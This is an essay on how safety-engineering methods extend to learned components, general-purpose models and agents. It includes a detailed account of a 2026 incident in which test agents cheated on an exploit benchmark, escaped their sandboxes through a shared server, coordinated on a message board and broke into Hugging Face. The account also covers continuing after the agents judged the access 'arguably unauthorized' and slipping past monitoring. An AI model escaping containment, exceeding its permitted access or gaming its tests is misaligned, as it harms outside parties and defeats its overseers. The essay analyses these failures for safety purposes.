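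Standards committees now accept different evidence for learned components than for conventional ones. Engineers show that a conventional component's code meets a complete specification, but for a learned component the newer documents let them rely on requirements for the data, measured performance and an argument that the two are sufficient. This replaces the old evidence for the component itself, but only supplements it for the vehicle or aircraft as a whole, where engineers still have to identify the hazards and justify the remaining risk.

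Whether the replacement is good enough will become clearer once assessors apply TS 22440 with the new IEC 61508, which together are meant to cover some learned components in safety functions. The extension will have worked if assessors can agree on which detectors belong in Class II and the approved ones prove safe in service. If assessors cannot agree, or if approved systems hurt people in ways that the required tests did not reveal, critics will have the kind of failure that their case has so far lacked. This will test only components whose function engineers can name in advance, such as braking for pedestrians.

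## Do the methods extend to general-purpose models and agents?

Engineers can build a safety argument around a component that brakes for pedestrians because they know what it is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed function. Its developers train it on broad data, and customers then find uses for it. A hospital might use it to draft discharge letters, while a bank uses the same model to write payroll software. Developers also build these models into agents, which use tools such as a web browser to work towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

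### What engineers lose without a fixed use

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps, with aircraft systems such as an autopilot as the example. The last column of the table applies the paper's diagnosis to a general-purpose model.

| Step | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Weather, aerodynamics, sensors, pilots | Unknown until a customer chooses a use |
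| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | Depends on the request |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | No complete list |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | No fixed hazards to write them for |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing new appears | No way to know when to stop |
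| 6. Specify how the system works | A design that engineers can follow | Nobody understands the trained model in detail |
| 7. Verify the system | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests of its behaviour |
| 8. Make the safety case | Combines the evidence from the other steps | Has gaps wherever they do |

Steps 6 and 7 are already difficult for a pedestrian detector. With general-purpose models, engineers also lose steps 1 to 5, and experience in aviation suggests that this loss is more serious. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of poor verification. They trace the failures to step 5 and sometimes to earlier steps. For example, engineers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

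Bloomfield and Rushby would leave steps 1 to 5 to whoever builds the application. Similarly, American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but approve software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Under this approach, the hospital could analyse what happens if a discharge letter gives the wrong dose, while the model's developer would supply more general claims about the model. Which general claims would help the hospital most is an open question.

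This division of labour is hard to maintain. The hospital can define an operational domain, such as writing letters for adult patients, with a doctor checking each letter before it is sent. But a doctor can paste in a child's record or ask about a drug interaction, and the model will probably answer. The hospital can also change the model's behaviour by rewording its standing instructions or connecting it to the prescribing system. Each change makes earlier tests less relevant, even if the model itself stays the same.

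### Safety cases for the most capable models

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, examine what this means for the safety case. They accept that existing safety cases can deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use. They nevertheless consider the traditional logic insufficient on its own for modern AI, for six reasons:

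- Developers discover some of a model's abilities and weaknesses only after training, or once people try it in realistic conditions.
- Testers often have no agreed right answer, so they argue that the model is no worse than an existing person or system that nobody ever certified.
- A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes.
- Developers and regulators rely on thresholds, such as the amount of computing used in training, which can be incomplete or inconsistent.
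- Abilities can emerge that no requirement mentions, so engineers cannot trace them to the design.
- The model's behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, tools and working practices around it.

Some of these problems also affect simpler learned components. Engineers cannot trace a pedestrian detector's behaviour to its design either, and people disagreed about tolerable risk long before AI. Two of the problems mark a larger change. A car maker can keep one version of its detector in service for years, but a hospital that rents access to a general-purpose model may have it replaced without warning. A general-purpose model may also have abilities its developers did not expect, such as breaking into computers, while a pedestrian detector may be worse at its task than its developers believe but will not acquire an unrelated skill of that kind.

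Lee and colleagues keep the basic structure of claims, arguments and evidence. They reviewed 112 studies and used them to classify the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases can contain. They provide reusable templates, along with patterns for four recurring problems: abilities discovered through testing, comparisons without a right answer, frequent updates and decisions based on thresholds. They apply the approach to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

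They also build on earlier work by Cârlan and colleagues on "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. For example, the hospital might claim that doctors correct the dose in fewer than one in a thousand letters. If the rate rose above that limit, or the supplier changed the model, the hospital would have to review the claim. This is a sensible extension of conventional monitoring, but it detects a problem only after some wrong doses have reached a doctor.

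Other researchers have written safety cases for particular dangers. Lee and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. If the argument is sound, the developer needs no further protection against that danger. The evidence comes from tests that must draw out the model's full ability, because failure on a weaker test proves little. As models improve, the argument eventually stops being true. The developer then has to show that its safeguards can contain a model that is able to do harm, and testing such a model is itself dangerous.

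### How safety engineers would adapt their methods

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote for a conference on the safety frameworks of AI companies, documents in which a company sets out how it will deal with dangerous capabilities. They would start with four questions:

1. **What is the system?** It includes the people who use the model and the service that delivers it, as well as the model. A faulty update can do harm even if the model is sound.
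2. **How good does it have to be?** Nuclear engineers choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and show that the plant can withstand them. AI companies tend to concentrate on catastrophes, but small risks also add up. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and people have a hundred million conversations a day, it gives such advice a hundred times a day.
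3. **How does the danger affect the way engineers build it?** Critical systems need different methods of development from everyday ones. Applying everyday methods more carefully is not enough.
4. **How much should people trust it?** Engineers should state how safe they think the system is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgement. They should also record doubts, called "defeaters", and answer each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk.

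By these standards, Bloomfield and Rushby found the existing frameworks weak. Companies tested models by having people attack them and corrected problems by training the same models further, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They wanted independent guards and several layers of protection. Their criticism dates from 2024, but the questions do not depend on a particular framework.

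In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises people who borrow safety techniques without their context. She argues that failure mode analysis and fault trees suit random hardware failures, and that engineers who use them to estimate software failure rates are unlikely to find the design problems that cause systematic failures. York's engineers nevertheless apply failure mode analysis to learned components. The two positions are compatible if engineers use the technique to trace an error's effects rather than to calculate how often it will occur. For a general-purpose model, however, engineers can trace those effects only within a particular application.

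Khlaaf considers the risks of general models intractable without a defined operational domain, so she would have developers define one for each use of a model and assess the risks within it. Enforcing such a domain is difficult. A car can check its position against a map, but a hospital may need another trained model to detect that a doctor's question falls outside the permitted use.

People often call the measures that keep a model within limits "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a paper in which York researchers ask whether this idea is too simple for general-purpose AI and propose replacing it with a hierarchy of controls, similar to the order of measures in the ISO/IEC guide. For an agent that sorts a company's email, the best protection against deleted messages would be to make the agent unable to delete them. The next best might be a system that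 keeps copies, followed by a person who approves each deletion. An instruction to be careful would come last. Many people would call all four measures "guardrails", although they differ greatly in strength.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, ask whether the AI needs to be safe at all. They distinguish a safe AI from the safe use of an AI that may be unreliable. In their example, a car's adaptive cruise control uses AI to drive smoothly, while a separate, simpler system intervenes to prevent collisions if the AI behaves oddly. The ride is then less comfortable, but the AI has caused a reliability problem and not a safety problem. As with the aircraft monitor, engineers can let the AI keep learning in service. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* also asks what it means for the use of AI to be safe.

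Winther and Fredriksen limit their argument to AI that controls physical equipment. The argument requires engineers to show that the AI cannot make the safety function fail. In a chemical plant, they can often do this by keeping the emergency shutdown separate from the controller. An agent with a good knowledge of computers might search for a connection between the two systems, which a faulty controller would not do.

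### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. In August it published a long technical report, which is summarized in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents worked in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them from reaching the internet or one another. But they could install software from an internal server that was connected to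 the internet.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began in May, during training, when an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

In late June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July because of the agents' heavy use. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the flaws they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found another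 way onto the internet and started a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Over the next three days, agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained more credentials and some internal data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

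The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page report focuses on how the agents used the message board to carry out the attack together. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report is useful evidence about the attack, but the public depends on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

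### Why the agents kept going

The agents' only goal seems to have been to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task they could not solve, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on it.

Most of them had already worked out the answer by cheating. They had also read public documents about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

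Shortly after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. The reasoning that OpenAI later published suggests that at least some agents did. One wrote that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is an imperfect guide to why it acts. Still, these agents had enough information to recognise the limit, and they continued despite recognising it.

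OpenAI also found that training had probably encouraged this behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, because doing so sometimes earned them higher rewards. Unauthorised communication also became more common during one such run. OpenAI thinks this began when agents that had learned to work together in approved ways also did so where they should have worked alone.

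### Which parts a hazard analysis would have covered

A conventional analyst would have recognised much of what went wrong. The table separates these parts of the incident from the less familiar ones.

| Part of the incident | What went wrong | Would conventional analysis cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The sandboxes relied on a server that was itself connected to the internet | Yes, as a single point of failure |
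| Permissions | Agents in many separate tests used the same login for the server | Yes, as a link between parts meant to be independent |
| Monitoring | Staff received an alert in June but let the test continue | Yes, by deciding in advance when to stop |
| Near misses | Testing resumed before leaders understood what the agents had done | Yes, through investigation before restarting |
| The route out | Agents searched for unknown flaws and combined them | Only in general terms |
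| Coordination | Agents on separate tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work | Poorly |

The ordinary failures were serious. The agents could create the first message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared login already let them leave files for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. As in the Cruise crash, people in one part of the company had information that people in another part needed.

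An analyst could have recommended better isolation without predicting the route out. Bloomfield and Rushby say the best argument that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb is that its core does not contain enough of the right material. This is much stronger than arguing that a core with enough material is very unlikely to reach a dangerous arrangement. OpenAI could have made a similarly strong argument if the sandboxes had had no direct or indirect connection to the internet. It could perhaps have copied the necessary software into each sandbox beforehand, although some tasks needed more access than that. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

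Conventional analysis is less useful once some connection remains, because the analyst has to judge how likely an agent is to find a way through. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the 1,000 agents cannot communicate, on average one of them will escape. If the first to escape can tell the others how, all of them may escape. Engineers know that identical copies can fail together on the same data, as the guidance computers on Ariane 5 did. These agents, however, are working on different tasks, and one agent's discovery can spread to others that would probably never have made it themselves.

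Even the one-in-a-thousand figure would be hard to justify. Unlike a cable's chance of breaking, an agent's chance of attacking a barrier rises when that is the only way to finish a task, and it changes again with the next version of the model. Analysts could use STPA, which needs no probabilities, to ask "what if the agent tries to get out?" They would then have to assume that the agent tries everything it can, as security engineers assume of an attacker.

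### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed its largest training runs and announced changes to security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over the files that contain its models. It is also setting stricter alignment requirements at each stage of a model's development.

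In York's hierarchy, a sandbox without an internet connection ranks near the top because it leaves the agents no way to reach other companies. Alignment training might rank even higher, since it would remove the danger at its source if the model never tried to escape. But a measure can rank that high only if engineers can show that it works, and a model's goals are far harder to inspect than a network connection.

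OpenAI is also spending much more on automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe, but it had left them out of the test. This is encouraging for customers, and shows how much the result of a safety analysis depends on the configuration tested. In its later investigation, OpenAI used monitors that it had improved with knowledge of what the agents had done, so they should be better at finding the same behaviour again than at finding something new.

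In September 2026 OpenAI also said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. Engineers usually present a safety case later, before a system enters service, and York's process for autonomous systems stops at that point. But the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI never intended to put into service, and the behaviour behind it first appeared in training. Developers would therefore have to treat training and testing themselves as hazardous operations.

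A safety case for a training run would be difficult to write, because nobody knows in advance what the trained model will be able to do. Developers could divide the run into stages and update the case at each one. They would also need to decide beforehand which observations should stop the run. Under such a rule, the message board would probably have been reason enough to stop in May. The requirement would be stronger if someone outside the company judged the case, which nobody did for SMIRK.

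### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against the "Engineering Conception", the view of some researchers that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They define AI safety by its aim, as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They also reject the narrower view that the field is about catastrophes from future systems, because it pushes aside work on present harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

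Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what existing research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm. They argue that the Engineering Conception does badly on both. For example, it leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, because nobody can answer that question with engineering methods. If funders and governments adopted this definition, they might neglect such work and consult the wrong experts. They add that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

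The Hugging Face attack only partly supports that last claim. The shared login and the ignored alerts have many analogues, but it is much harder to find analogues for how the agents searched for a way around their limits and spread what they found.

The wider argument depends on defining safety engineering by its present methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the Engineering Conception would be the same as their own if only the aim of preventing harm mattered. But safety engineers have changed their methods before, as they did for software, so their current techniques are a poor guide to what the discipline can include. A better reason for keeping the two fields distinct is that some questions about AI harm, such as who should be allowed to build a dangerous model, are not engineering questions.

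Khlaaf thinks AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. In her terms, alignment means that a system does what people want, which makes it an ordinary system requirement, while safety is about the harm a system can do even when it meets its requirements. For a self-driving car, "move into the correct lane before a turn" is a system requirement, while "do not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply" is a safety requirement.

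Khlaaf's distinction applies well to the July test. The requirement was "Solve the task", and OpenAI needed a separate constraint that nothing outside the sandbox may change, however the agents pursued the task. Alignment still matters for safety under this distinction. If outer barriers can fail, engineers will also want a model that respects the constraint by itself, and producing one is alignment research. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

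### An adversary that the developer has built

Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. By this definition, the July attack was a security problem for Hugging Face and a safety problem for OpenAI, whose system did the harm. Inside OpenAI, however, the agents behaved like intruders towards the servers meant to contain them.

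Security engineers have a more suitable assumption for designing those barriers. They assume that an adversary will look for the weakest point, share what it learns and try again, rather than that flaws will appear at random. This assumption is right even if the adversary is not malicious. Security engineers already plan for insiders, such as employees who misuse access they need for their work, and an agent with a login is a similar case. Nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", the attacker that a plant must resist. An AI developer could do the same for its own models, although it would have to keep updating the definition as the models improved.

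Safety engineers add what this assumption lacks by asking who could be hurt, which harms are tolerable and what the system should do when a barrier fails, and by requiring an argument that the answers are good enough. The two professions already work together on systems that an attacker could make dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a British security agency's guidance, which uses the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe."

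Neither profession has much experience with an adversary built by its own side. OpenAI has powerful advantages over its models that a bank lacks over burglars. It can change the rewards used to train them, read their written reasoning and remove tasks that may have no solution. These advantages also create a new problem, because training a model on examples of misbehaviour that monitors have caught may teach it to evade the monitors instead of behaving better.

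Engineers can therefore use security methods for the barriers and safety methods for the consequences, but they need something else for the model's own choices. Safety engineers always look for a safe state, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor. For an agent with an impossible task, the safe state is to report that it cannot finish. OpenAI's agents could have done that at any time, but training had given them little reason to. Developers can try to make giving up an acceptable outcome. To rely on this in a safety case, they would also have to show that the agent will still give up when it is more capable, believes nobody is watching and has just received an alternative suggestion from another agent.
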